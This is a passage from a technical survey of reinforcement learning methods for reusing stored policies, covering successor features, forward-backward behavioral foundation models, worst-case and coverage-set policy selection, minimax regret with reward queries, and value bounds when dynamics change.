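A finite list leaves gaps between the stored tasks. In principle, a planner could fill them by keeping the successor features of every policy. Brantley, Mehri and Gordon (2021), in *Successor Feature Sets*, show that in each state these vectors form a convex set whose corners belong to policies that are optimal there for some $w$. The best value for a new reward is the largest dot product between $w$ and any point in the set. The set is a smaller image of the occupancy polytope and can have very many corners. Brantley and colleagues compute it for small mazes and say that their exact method does not scale to large environments.

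Behavioral foundation models approximate the same idea with neural networks. They learn a family of policies $\pi_z$ instead of a list, with one policy for each vector $z$ in a space of perhaps a few hundred dimensions. Training uses no task rewards. When a reward is specified, a short calculation turns it into a $z$, and the model runs $\pi_z$ without further training.

The best-known way to build such a family is the forward-backward representation from *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021). It starts from the discounted number of future visits to each state,

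$$M^{\pi}(s,a,s') = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_{t+1} = s' \mid s_0 = s,\, a_0 = a,\, \pi),$$

and takes rewards to depend on the state that the process reaches. The method then has five steps.

1. Collect many transitions without rewards, and let $\rho(s)$ be the share of state $s$ in the data.
2. Train a forward network $F$ and a backward network $B$ so that their dot product predicts future visits: $M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s')$. The training signal is a Bellman equation, in which the visits from now on are the next state plus $\gamma$ times the visits from there.
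3. At the same time, train $\pi_z$ to choose the action with the largest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$.
4. When a reward $r$ arrives, take a sample of states from the data and average $r(s)B(s)$ over them. Call the result $z_r$.
5. Run the policy $\pi_{z_r}$.

To see why this works, multiply the predicted visits by the reward and add up over states:

$$Q^{\pi_z}_r(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')\, r(s') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top \sum_{s'} \rho(s')\,B(s')\,r(s') = F(s,a,z)^\top z_r.$$

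If $z = z_r$, the right-hand side is the quantity that $\pi_z$ maximises in step 3. The policy therefore always takes the action that maximises its own action-value function, so that function satisfies the Bellman optimality equation for $r$ and the policy is optimal. This argument requires the factorisation in step 2 to be exact.

The family can contain an optimal policy for every reward if the model has as many dimensions as there are states. Let $B(s)$ have the entry $1/\rho(s)$ in the position for state $s$ and zeros elsewhere. Then $F$ is the list of future visits and $z_r$ is the reward function itself. A model with a few hundred dimensions has to compress this list, so its family must lack an optimal policy for some rewards.

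The two networks are successor features in another form. $F$ contains the successor features of a rescaled $B$, $z$ takes the place of $w$, and the average in step 4 is the least-squares fit of the reward to the rescaled $B$. The model learns the features together with the policies instead of being given them in advance. This makes training circular, because $F$ and the policies depend on each other. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) proposes a one-step variant that learns $F$ and $B$ for the behaviour in the dataset and then derives the policies from $F$. One step of improvement is easier to learn but may not reach the optimal policy.

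Even an exact forward-backward model handles only objectives that are sums of rewards. Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) note in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* that the family may consist entirely of deterministic policies. Deterministic policies are enough for any known reward, but not for worst-case planning. In the one-state example with rewards $t$ and $1-t$, the best guarantee of 5 requires choosing each action with equal probability, and the family might contain only "always action 1" and "always action 2". Bagatella and colleagues add an entropy bonus during training so that the family includes random policies. They prove that an exact model of this kind contains a nearly optimal policy for any differentiable function of the occupancies, though the planner then has to search for the right $z$.

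### Turning a reward into a vector

Behavioral foundation models also need features that can express the reward. In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of learning features on 16 simulated movement tasks, such as making a two-legged walker run or a four-legged one jump. The maximum return was 1,000. Features from an untrained network averaged 170 over the tasks, forward-backward features averaged 576, and a related method averaged 580. The paper's own, simpler method, which trains the features to predict the next state's features and penalises features that resemble one another, averaged 586. Learning the features clearly helped, but the differences among the three learned versions are small compared with the variation between training runs.

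The planner may also miss a good policy that is in the family. Least squares minimises the average error over the data, which can give the wrong answer when valuable states are rare. Suppose a single feature equals 1 in 90 states that each have a reward of 1, and −1 in 10 states that each have a reward of 5. The best fit is $z = 0.4$, which assigns a reward of 0.4 to the common states and −0.4 to the rare ones. The resulting policy avoids the most valuable states, while the policy for $z = -1$ would head towards them.

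Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, address this by adjusting $z$ after the fit. Their method widens the gap between the predicted rewards of high-reward and low-reward states while staying close to the least-squares predictions. They justify it by showing that the loss from using a fitted reward is at most the product of the largest reward error and the difference between the state visits of the chosen policy and those of the optimal one. A poor fit is therefore harmless if it leads to the right behaviour. The adjustment improved performance on 18 of 20 standard control tasks and 42 of 45 tasks with a simulated humanoid. With a forward-backward model, it raised the success rate in one maze from 77.5% to 88.8% but lowered it in a larger maze from 51.5% to 45.7%.

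In *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) also keep the trained networks fixed and search for a better $z$. They observe that $F$ and $B$ already contain an estimate of how often each policy would visit the states in the dataset. They use it to reweight the recorded rewards, which lets them estimate a policy's return without running it. On 16 control tasks, this raised the average return of a forward-backward model from 592.5 to 627.2. On eight harder maze and manipulation problems, the average success rate rose only from 0.45 to 0.47, and success rates fell on three of the eight.

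### A humanoid robot

In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied the forward-backward method to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 controllable joints. They trained the model in simulation, using 40 recorded human motions, each several minutes long, to keep the movements natural. The policies maximise $F(s,a,z)^\top z$ plus two terms, one for human-like movement and one for avoiding unsafe behaviour such as pushing a joint to its limit. The policies are therefore not meant to be optimal for the task reward alone.

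One model can follow a recorded motion, move to a given pose or maximise a reward. On the real robot, Li and colleagues tried rewards for walking at a given speed and direction, raising the wrists, and sitting or crouching, and the robot performed these behaviours without retraining. They could also add rewards together, for instance to make it walk backwards with its arms raised. The vector for a sum of two rewards is the sum of their vectors, because $z_r$ is an average of $r(s)B(s)$. The robot runs a single policy that the model has learned for the direction of the combined vector, rather than alternating between two behaviours.

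The evidence from the real robot is mostly demonstrations, and the measurements come from simulation. In simulation, an idealised model with full information and fixed physics had an average return of 299.3 on reward tasks. The version built for the real robot, which uses only sensor readings and was trained with randomly varied physics, reached 221.9, or 26% less. Its error in following motions was only 2.5% larger. Li and colleagues attribute the difference in return partly to rewards that are zero in most states, so that even slightly imperfect behaviour can lose much of the reward. They also suspect that inferring $z$ from the reward had become less reliable. Repeating this inference with different samples of states can produce different policies for the same reward, and for one of the rewards they examined, a few trials performed very badly.

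The inputs to a robot's model limit which rewards it can express. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) points out that the backward network of the G1 controller receives only the position and movement of the robot's own body. A reward for opening a door or moving a cube is not a function of those inputs, so no $z$ represents it. *I-BFM* (2026) adds the state of objects and contacts to the model, which allows rewards that depend on them.

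Leaving information out of the backward network can be useful. In *P-BFM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the policy a depth camera but keep all terrain information out of $B$. A reward for raising an arm then has the same $z$ on stairs as on flat ground, and the policy adapts its steps to what the camera sees. Because the policy observes the terrain, different terrains are different situations within one model, not the unseen changes in dynamics that a later section discusses. With $z$ alone, the robot could drift off course or step in place before an obstacle, so Wang and colleagues added separate instructions for heading and speed. Training took about ten hours on eight graphics processors, after which the same policy ran on a real G1.

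### Combining language models

Text generation fits the assumption of fixed dynamics unusually well. The state is the prompt and the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the next state is the current state with that token added. Only the reward changes, for example when one user wants brief answers and another wants thorough ones.

*Collab* (2025) combines several existing language models for a new target reward, without training a model on that reward. At each token, the method estimates how much target reward each model's continuation would earn and uses the token from the model with the highest estimate. Like GPI, it compares the models at every step, so one answer can draw on several of them.

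The GPI guarantee holds only to the extent that the estimates are accurate. A reward for a whole answer is rarely a weighted sum of features for which the models have stored totals, so the estimates usually can't be computed with a dot product. Choosing the best model exactly would require searching all possible continuations, which *Collab* calls infeasible for language models, so it uses what it describes as a "crude proxy". If the proxy overrates one model's continuation, switching to that model could produce a worse answer than using the best single model throughout.

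## Choosing which policies to store

The set-max policy and GPI both depend on which policies the planner has stored. Suppose the courier robot had stored only its parcel policy and a customer wanted only letters. Both actions in the east room would have an estimated value of zero, so the robot might never reach the four letters next door. Each stored policy takes a training run, so the planner has to decide in advance which rewards to train for.

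One approach repeatedly trains a new policy for the reward that the current set handles worst. Another keeps adding policies until the set contains an optimal policy for every possible reward. The first approach can stop much sooner.

### Training for the worst reward

Zahavy and colleagues look for the set of policies whose set-max policy has the best worst-case return. Searching over all possible sets is hard, so their algorithm adds one policy at a time. A reward is a weight vector $w$ of length at most 1, and every feature lies between 0 and 1. Let $\psi^i$ be the successor features of stored policy $i$, averaged over starting states and multiplied by $1-\gamma$. The algorithm has four steps.

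1. Draw a random reward, train a policy for it and store the policy.
2. Find the worst reward $\bar w$ for the current set, which is the $w$ that minimises $\max_i w^\top \psi^i$. Let $\bar v$ be the set's return under $\bar w$.
3. Train a policy for $\bar w$.
4. If the new policy earns more than $\bar v$ under $\bar w$, store it and go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

Step 2 is a small convex problem that standard solvers handle quickly. Most of the computation is in step 3, which requires a full training run each time.

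Zahavy and colleagues prove that every policy the algorithm adds strictly raises the worst-case return. Their proof relies on the worst reward being unique. This holds because the possible rewards form a ball, unless the guarantee is already zero, which no set can exceed. The new policy raises the set's return under the worst reward. Every other reward already gave a higher return, and storing an extra policy cannot lower it, so the minimum over all rewards goes up.

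The reward weights are confined to a ball, so a reward that penalises one feature heavily must penalise the others less. The worst reward therefore changes as policies are added to the set. If each weight could instead be anything from −1 to 1 independently of the others, the worst reward would be −1 for every feature, whichever policies were stored. The algorithm would train one policy for that reward and then stop.

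### Where the algorithm stops

When the algorithm stops, no single additional policy would improve the worst case. Zahavy and colleagues say that in general they cannot tell what value the set has reached by then. Although their paper does not state it, strong duality implies that, with an exact solver, this value equals the worst-case return of the best single randomised policy.

To see this, suppose that the algorithm has just stopped. No policy earns more than $\bar v$ under $\bar w$, so

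$$\bar v = \max_\pi \bar w^\top \psi^\pi \;\ge\; \min_w \max_\pi w^\top \psi^\pi \;\ge\; \min_w \max_i w^\top \psi^i = \bar v.$$

All these quantities are therefore equal. The quantity after the first inequality sign is what a planner could guarantee if it could choose any policy after seeing the reward. By strong duality, it equals what the best policy chosen without seeing the reward can guarantee. The algorithm reaches this point because there are finitely many deterministic policies and it never stores the same one twice.

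The final set therefore has no better worst case than a single policy would have had, but it earns higher returns under other rewards. Suppose there are four kinds of state, each with a feature that indicates whether the agent is in it, and the agent can divide its time among the four kinds as it likes. One option is to store a single policy that spends a quarter of its time in each kind. Another is to store four specialists, each of which spends all its time in a different kind.

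| Reward weights | One balanced policy | Four specialists |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 on every feature (the worst case) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 on feature 1, 0 on the others | 0.25 | 1 |
| Average over all rewards of length 1 | 0 | 0.55 |

The worst case of −0.5 is also the general limit of $-1/\sqrt{d}$ for features of this kind, with $d = 4$.

Whether the algorithm finds all four specialists depends on which optimal policy training produces at each step. The policy for a random initial reward is a specialist, say in feature 1, and its worst-case return is −1. The worst reward for it penalises feature 1 alone, so any policy that avoids feature 1 is optimal for that reward. If training always produces another specialist, the guarantee rises from −1 to −0.71, −0.58 and finally −0.5, and the set ends up with four policies. But training might produce a policy that divides its time equally among features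 2, 3 and 4. The guarantee would then rise to −0.5 in one step, and the algorithm would stop with two policies. This pair earns only one third when the reward is for feature 2 alone.

Zahavy and colleagues also show how to store fewer policies. They call a stored policy active if its return under the current worst reward equals $\bar v$. Deleting the inactive policies leaves the worst case unchanged, and the next policy added is still certain to improve it. At the stopping point, some mixture of the active policies is the best single randomised policy.

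However, deleting inactive policies can lower the return under other rewards. Suppose one stored policy has successor features (0.3, 0.3) and another has (1, 0). Under the worst reward, which gives both features a weight of −0.71, the first policy earns −0.42 and the second earns −0.71, so the second is inactive. Deleting it would lower the return for a reward on feature 1 alone from 1 to 0.3.

### The 2021 experiments

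Zahavy and colleagues first tested the algorithm in a 10-by-10 grid containing four classes of items. The agent started in a random cell, and the five features indicated which class of item was in its current cell, if any. They trained each policy for 500,000 steps and used another 500,000 to estimate its successor features. The worst-case return rose with each new policy and reached the theoretical limit of about −0.45 within three iterations. The result also shows that a set can reach the best possible worst case without a specialist for each feature, since there were five features and only three policies.

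With ten features, the algorithm got closer to the limit than two simpler ways of choosing rewards to train on: one feature at a time, and random directions. All three methods improved as the sets grew.

Zahavy and colleagues then measured average returns on 500 rewards drawn at random from the ball, and repeated the procedure with ten random seeds. The algorithm needed two policies to reach an average of 0.07, while each of the simpler methods needed four. For an average of 0.1, it needed four policies and the others needed seven and nine. They found this somewhat surprising, since the algorithm optimizes only for the worst case. Average returns for sets of the same size differed less than these counts suggest, but storing fewer policies means fewer training runs.

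In a variation, the weights had to average zero, so a reward could not penalise every feature at once. The resulting policies concentrated more on particular items. This restriction could therefore help a planner who expects tasks to reward some features and penalise others.

The second group of experiments used six simulated bodies (Acrobot, Cheetah, Fish, Hopper, Pendulum and Walker) from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of control problems. The features were the positions and velocities the agent observed, from 3 for Pendulum to 24 for Walker. Each policy trained for 2 million steps. The worst-case return, averaged over ten seeds, again rose as the set grew. Cheetah, Hopper and Walker learned different ways of moving and several postures, including some the researchers called "yoga poses", although training never used the suite's task rewards.

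These results show that the algorithm produces varied behaviour on more complicated bodies. Zahavy and colleagues reported no transfer tests or comparisons with other methods on the Control Suite, so we don't know how useful the policies would be for a new task. Training with neural networks is also inexact, so the algorithm might miss a better policy and stop too early.

### Covering every reward

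A planner who wants to do well under every reward needs a different stopping rule. In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, Regan and Boutilier (2010) call a policy nondominated if it is optimal for at least one possible reward. A planner who stored all the nondominated policies could always run an optimal one.

Often some of the policies don't need to be stored. In the four-feature example, the balanced policy is optimal when all the weights are equal, but so is every specialist. The four specialists alone are enough for any reward. Researchers in multi-objective planning call a set of policies like this, with at least one optimal policy for every weight vector, a convex coverage set.

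The courier robot's coverage set has three policies. Averaged over the two starting rooms, the parcel policy has successor features (1.5, 0) and the letter policy has (0, 1.5). A third policy walks on from both rooms and takes the larger pile, which gives (1, 1). Suppose the weights on parcels and letters are non-negative and add up to 1. The parcel policy is optimal if the weight on parcels is at least two thirds, the letter policy if it is at most one third, and the third policy in between.

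In *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) adapted optimistic linear support, a method from multi-objective planning, to find such sets.

1. Train a policy for each reward that counts only one feature.
2. Find the corner weights of the current set. With two features, these are the weights at which the best stored policy changes.
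3. For each corner weight, compute an upper bound on the optimal return. The bound comes from a linear program, which uses the fact that no policy can beat the optimal returns already found for other weights.
4. Train a policy for the corner weight where this bound is furthest above the stored set's return.
5. If the policy's successor features are new, store it and update the corner weights. Repeat from step 3 until there are no corner weights left to check.

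For the courier, the method makes five training runs.

| Weights (parcels, letters) | Best stored return | Upper bound | Optimal return | Policy added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | – | – | 1.5 | Parcel |
| (0, 1) | 0 | – | 1.5 | Letter |
| (1/2, 1/2) | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1 | Walk on from both rooms |
| (2/3, 1/3) | 1 | 1.17 | 1 | None |
| (1/3, 2/3) | 1 | 1.17 | 1 | None |

The last two runs add no policies, but they prove that the set is complete. In general, the number of runs is at most proportional to the number of policies in the coverage set plus the number of its corner weights.

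Checking the corner weights is enough. In the region where one stored policy is the best in the set, the set's return is linear in $w$. The optimal return is the maximum of many linear functions, so it is convex, and the gap between the two is also convex. A convex function on a flat-sided region has its maximum at a corner, so if the gap is zero at every corner, it is zero everywhere.

Alegre and colleagues prove that once the method finishes, GPI needs no further training to be optimal for every weight vector the method covers. The set-max policy is also optimal, because the store always contains an optimal policy for each of these vectors. If training only finds policies within $\varepsilon$ of optimal, the finished set is also within $\varepsilon$ of optimal. A planner can get the same guarantee by stopping early, once the possible gain is at most $\varepsilon$ at every corner weight.

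GPI may need fewer policies than the set-max policy does. With only the parcel and letter policies stored, GPI acts optimally for every non-negative combination of the courier's two features. Storing the third policy would reduce the robot's computation but wouldn't improve its return.

The guarantee covers only non-negative weights. To cover rewards that penalise a feature, the planner has to add the negative of that feature as another feature, which makes the coverage set larger. Alegre and colleagues describe the limit to non-negative weights as no real restriction because rescaling a reward does not change its optimal policies, but rescaling cannot make a negative weight positive.

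### How the two methods compare

Alegre and colleagues tested their method against the worst-case algorithm and against training on random rewards. In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine on a small grid collects treasure while losing a point at every step, and the weights set the relative importance of treasure and time. As strong duality predicts, the worst-case algorithm stopped adding policies once it had solved the reward with the lowest optimal return, which here counts only time. Optimistic linear support continued to improve, and after it had stored three policies, GPI could reproduce every policy in the coverage set.

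The other two problems gave similar results. In a four-room building with three classes of objects, the worst-case algorithm had the better set of policies for the first five iterations but stopped improving after that. In the third problem, a simulated robot arm had to reach towards four targets. Optimistic linear support solved it in five iterations, while the other methods had not quite matched its result after about three times as many. This problem required neural networks, so the exact guarantee did not apply.

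These tests measured average return over random weights, which the worst-case algorithm is not designed to maximise, so they do not show that it failed at its own objective. Given these results, though, a planner who wants good returns on all tasks should not assume that the set is complete when the algorithm stops. The algorithm's lead in the four-room building suggests that it can still be a good choice for a planner who can store only a few policies.

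### How large a covering set can be

Covering every reward can require storing an enormous number of policies. Oh and Kim (2011), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, note that the number of nondominated policies can equal the number of deterministic policies, which is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states.

In practice, the number of policies depends more on the reward than on the size of the MDP. Regan and Boutilier generated random problems with 64 states and varied the number of unknown quantities in the reward.

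| Unknown quantities in the reward | Average number of nondominated policies | Average time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The averages are over 20 problems, and the number of policies varied widely among them. With eight unknowns, the standard deviation was 5,514. By contrast, when the reward depended on only two attributes of the state, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the average number of policies from about 3 to 11.

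Oh and Kim found a faster way to list the nondominated policies. Each is optimal in its own flat-sided region of reward space, and these regions tile the space. Their algorithm starts in one region, crosses each of its boundaries to find the neighbouring policies, and continues until it has visited every region. The running time grows in proportion to the number of policies listed, and the method was often orders of magnitude faster than the earlier one. It doesn't shorten the list, though. Their random problems with 64 states and a four-dimensional reward had 10,697 nondominated policies on average.

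Most of these policies add very little. Regan and Boutilier's method can also store the most valuable policies first. When Oh and Kim tested it on the problems with 10,697 policies, about 72 were enough to compute the best achievable maximum regret with an error below 5%. Their own approximate method needed about 730 policies for the same accuracy because it did not put the most valuable ones first, but it took 26 seconds instead of 243.

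### Minimax regret

Regret is a natural measure of how good an incomplete set of policies is. The set's regret under a reward is the optimal return minus the return of the best stored policy. Optimistic linear support is designed to reduce the largest regret across rewards, while the algorithm of Zahavy and colleagues raises the lowest return. The balanced policy alone has the same lowest return as the set of four specialists, but that set has no regret under any reward.

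A planner who must commit to one policy before learning the reward can also use regret. The minimax regret policy solves

$$\min_{\mu \in \mathcal{Q}}\; \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; \big[\, V(r) - \mu^\top r \,\big], \qquad V(r) = \max_{\nu \in \mathcal{Q}} \nu^\top r,$$

where $\mathcal{Q}$ is again the polytope of occupancy measures. Xu and Mannor (2009), in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*, describe the quantity in brackets as the gap between the best strategy chosen after the reward is revealed and the strategy chosen before.

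The machine example shows how minimising the maximum regret differs from maximising the worst-case return. With a repair cost between 1 and 4, the maximum regret is 0.8 for "always slow", which has the best worst-case return, and 0.4 for "always fast". A mixture with two thirds of its weight on "always fast" lowers the maximum regret to 0.27, the lowest possible. The equivalent stationary policy runs the machine fast with probability 0.62. Its worst-case return is 1.73, compared with 2 for "always slow".

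Xu and Mannor prove that finding the minimax regret policy is NP-hard, whereas a linear program can maximise the worst-case return. The two problems already differ when the planner evaluates a single policy. Computing its worst-case return means minimising a linear function of the reward, but computing its maximum regret means maximising $V(r) - \mu^\top r$, which is convex in $r$ and can have a local maximum at each of many corners of $\mathcal{R}$.

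The problem is easy with a short list of candidate rewards. The planner can solve one ordinary MDP for each candidate to find $V(r)$, then use a linear program to choose the policy. A short list of nondominated policies also makes it easy, because the planner can calculate the maximum regret relative to each policy with a small linear program. Regan and Boutilier had neither list in their 2009 work, so they used an integer program with a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair, which was practical only for small MDPs. A simpler approximation that let these variables take fractional values was much faster, with an average error well below 10%.

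The list of nondominated policies contains everything needed to build the minimax regret policy. Let $\nu_1, \dots, \nu_m$ be their occupancy measures, and take any other policy $\mu$. If $\mathcal{R}$ is compact and convex, the minimax theorem gives

$$\max_{\lambda}\; \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \Big(\sum_j \lambda_j \nu_j - \mu\Big)^{\!\top} r \;=\; \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big[\, V(r) - \mu^\top r \,\big] \;\ge\; 0,$$

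where $\lambda$ ranges over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. So there is a mixture of nondominated policies that does at least as well as $\mu$ under every possible reward. One of these mixtures must therefore minimise the maximum regret. Oh and Kim present a linear program by Xu and Mannor that finds the probabilities directly, although its size grows with the number of nondominated policies.

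If the operator will learn the repair cost before acting, storing "always slow" and "always fast" separately reduces the regret from 0.27 to zero.

### Asking about the reward

Sometimes the planner can ask a user about the reward before choosing a policy. Regan and Boutilier use yes-or-no questions, such as whether a particular reward is at least the midpoint of its current range. Either answer halves the range.

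For the machine, the operator could ask whether a repair costs more than 2.5. If it doesn't, "always fast" is optimal for every remaining cost, because the two policies tie at a cost of 3. The operator can then stop asking. If it does, the smallest achievable maximum regret falls from 0.27 to 0.13. The operator could next ask whether a repair costs more than 3.25, and if so, "always slow" is optimal.

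When many rewards are uncertain, the planner also has to decide which one to ask about. Regan and Boutilier use two policies to choose, the current minimax regret policy and the optimal policy for the reward function that maximizes the first policy's regret. They multiply the width of each state-action pair's reward range by how often the process visits the pair under these policies, and ask about the pair with the highest product. If neither policy visits a pair, learning its reward would not reduce the maximum regret.

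They tested this on 20 random MDPs, each with 10 states, five actions and 50 unknown rewards, and simulated the user's answers. The planner needed fewer than 100 questions on average to prove that its policy was optimal, and usually fewer than 50 to find a nearly optimal one. Most of the rewards were still poorly known, since the total width of their ranges was 68% of its initial value. Always asking about the widest range reduced this total to 16%, but lowered regret more slowly.

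In another test, the planner had to divide computing resources between two servers with changing demand. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which concerned only 12% of the 900 state-action pairs. Questions chosen using worst-case return covered 68% of the pairs and reduced regret less.

As answers shrink the set of possible rewards, some nondominated policies are no longer optimal for any remaining reward. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier delete these policies after each answer and use the space for new ones that reduce the largest error over the remaining rewards. They find the new policies by checking the corners of regions, as optimistic linear support does. Both methods are adapted from Hsien-Te Cheng's 1988 algorithm for POMDPs.

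They tried this on a model of a system that guides people with dementia through everyday tasks such as washing their hands. The system can wait, give a more or less intrusive prompt, or call a caregiver. The reward has 12 unknown quantities, including the value of finishing the task and the penalty for each kind of prompt, and the planner has to learn them from the caregiver. To keep each calculation under a second, the planner stored fewer than 5% of the nondominated policies, and it had ten seconds to update the set while waiting for each answer.

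With these updates, the planner found an optimal policy after about 60 simulated answers. With a fixed set of policies, it could not reduce the bound on its regret below about 18% of the initial level, however many questions it asked. It needed almost 35 questions to reach 20%, compared with about 12 when it updated the set.

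## Why stored policies combine poorly when the dynamics change

The courier robot could serve a new customer at once because only the prices had changed since it computed the successor features of its two policies. If the building or the robot changes, those features are wrong, and so are the action values that GPI calculates from them.

Barreto and colleagues point out that successor features split a value into two parts, so a change in either the reward or the dynamics requires relearning only one of them. A new reward changes the weights $w$, which for the courier are two numbers, but new dynamics change the much larger part, $\psi$, which the planner has stored for every policy, state and action.

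### Stale values

Suppose the robot's battery has worn out, so that half the time it dies on the way to the next room and the job ends with no payment. The customer still pays 3 for a parcel and 2 for a letter. For each action, the table gives the highest value that any stored policy achieves after that action.

| Start | Action | Stored value | Value with the worn battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | Take the parcel | 3 | 3 |
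| East | Walk on | 4 | 2 |
| West | Take the letter | 2 | 2 |
| West | Walk on | 6 | 3 |

Using the stored values, GPI walks on from both rooms and earns 2.5 on average. The parcel policy takes the parcel in the east room and walks on only from the west room, so it earns 3. GPI now does worse than one of the policies it combines, which its guarantee had ruled out. With the values in the last column, GPI would also take the parcel in the east room and earn 3.

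The earlier bound of $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ on the loss from inaccurate values holds whatever the cause of the errors. Here the largest error is 3 and $\gamma$ is one half, so the bound is 12. No stored policy earns more than 3 from either room, so the bound is too loose to be useful to the planner.

New weights can sometimes account for a change in the dynamics. Barreto and colleagues mention that a weight can represent how available a feature is as well as how desirable it is. If the courier had separate features for items from the further rooms, halving their weights would give exactly the right values for the worn battery. This works because the robot walks at most once per job, so the failure rate multiplies each total by the same factor. If some routes needed two walks and others one, no single factor would be right for both. The planner would also have to know the failure rate to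 set the weights.

### How far a value can move

The standard bound on the damage is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. It compares the value of one policy in two MDPs with the same states and actions. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and differ by at most $\varepsilon$ between the two MDPs. Let $\delta$ be the largest share of next-state probability that differs for any state and action, so $\delta = 0.01$ means that at most 1% of the probability has moved to other next states. The values then differ by at most

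$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

A reward error lowers the return by at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and the discounted number of steps is $1/(1-\gamma)$. A dynamics error can send the process to a worse state, which may eliminate all the reward that would have followed. That loss can be up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ at each step, which is why the second term has a square. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) draws the same contrast and calls reward error "not severe" by comparison. For rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the second term is multiplied by $R_{\max}$, as in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026).

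With a discount factor of 0.99, the highest possible value is 100. A reward error of 0.01 can then change a value by at most 1. If 1% of the transition probability moves instead, the bound on the change is 99, almost the whole range.

The true worst case is about half of that. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the usual proof overcounts. It adds a new error at every step, and over a long run these errors add up to more than the total probability. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two distributions over states still overlap. At least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the overlap survives each step, so the values differ by at most

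$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}.$$

For $\delta = 0.01$ and no reward error, this bound is 49.75. No smaller bound is possible, because a two-state process reaches this one. The first state gives a reward of 1 at every step and the second gives none. Under the original dynamics, the process never leaves its starting state. If the new dynamics move it from the first state to the second with probability 0.01 at each step, the value of the first state falls from 100 to 50.25. The earlier example with a risky action that can end all reward has the same structure.

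A planner who keeps using the old optimal policy can lose up to twice the bound compared with the best policy for the new dynamics, because the old policy may be worth less than before while another policy may be worth more.

These bounds assume the worst error in every state. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version that averages the error over the state-action pairs the policy visits, so a change in a part of the world the policy avoids does no harm. For example, the worn battery doesn't affect the parcel policy in the east room. GPI has less protection, because a stale value can lead it into the part that has changed.

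### What is possible with a list of known dynamics

A planner can still reuse stored policies under new dynamics if it has a finite list of possible kernels. It can compute the successor features of every stored policy under every kernel and keep them in a table. Once it learns the true kernel and the reward, it uses the features for that kernel. Those features are correct, so GPI has its full guarantee again. The courier would need one set of features for a good battery and another for a worn one.

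Reusing stored policies takes much more computation when the dynamics change than when only the rewards change. With ten stored policies, each new reward requires ten dot products per action, while each new transition kernel requires ten policy evaluations, each of which means solving a system of linear equations or running the policy many times. Barreto and colleagues ask why anyone would evaluate old policies, which may be mediocre for the new task, when the same effort could go into computing better ones. Their answer for new rewards is that evaluation with successor features takes almost no computation, but there is no such answer for new dynamics.

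Interpolating between the values for listed kernels can lead the planner to choose the wrong action for an unlisted one. In the earlier example, the safe action is worth 10, and the risky one gives a reward of 2 but ends all later reward with probability $p$. With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the risk is worth 20 at $p = 0$ and 7.14 at $p = 0.2$. Interpolating between these values for $p = 0.15$ gives 10.36, so the planner would take the risk. The true value is 8.51, so the safe action is better.

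The planner must also find out which kernel is true. A customer can give it a price list, but it has to detect for itself that a battery has worn out or a floor has become slippery. If it picks the wrong entry in its table, its values will be as out of date as if it had no table.

### A few policies for millions of models

Researchers in formal verification, who prove that systems meet a specification, have built large policy tables for cases where the planner can observe which model it faces. *Policies Grow on Trees* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that carries coffee across a room to a desk. The robot sometimes slips, and a chair is in its way, in a position that varies from room to room. The manufacturer wants the robot to reach the desk with at least 99% probability. The robot scans the room when it enters, so it knows where the chair is before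 it chooses a route.

Finding a policy for each known model separately takes polynomial time, but there may be millions of models. Deciding whether one deterministic stationary policy works in all of them is NP-complete. Andriushchenko and colleagues instead look for policies that each cover a large group of models.

1. Set up a game for the whole family of models. At each step the planner picks an action, and an opponent then picks the model that determines what happens.
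2. If the planner can still reach the target with the required probability, store its policy. It works in every model of the family.
3. If not, check whether the planner would fail even if it could pick the models itself. If so, record that none of these models has a solution.
4. Otherwise, split the family in two and start again with each part.

The result is a tree of questions about the model, such as whether the chair is on the left, with a policy at the end of each branch. A final step merges policies that don't conflict. In one benchmark, 246 policies were enough for 94 million models. Computing these policies took less than 30 minutes, while solving the models one at a time covered only 3.7% of them in 24 hours.

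This small number of policies is enough partly because each one only has to meet a threshold. If every model needed its own optimal policy, the tree could be far larger.

The opponent in the game can switch models at every step, so the first two steps of the method amount to robust planning with an sa-rectangular set, and the method is pessimistic in the same way. In another benchmark, a robot had to deliver coffee to four desks in unknown positions. A single policy that visits every cell of the room would work in all of the roughly 7,000 models, but in the game the opponent can keep moving a desk away from the robot. The method produced 2,238 policies and took longer than solving the models one by one.

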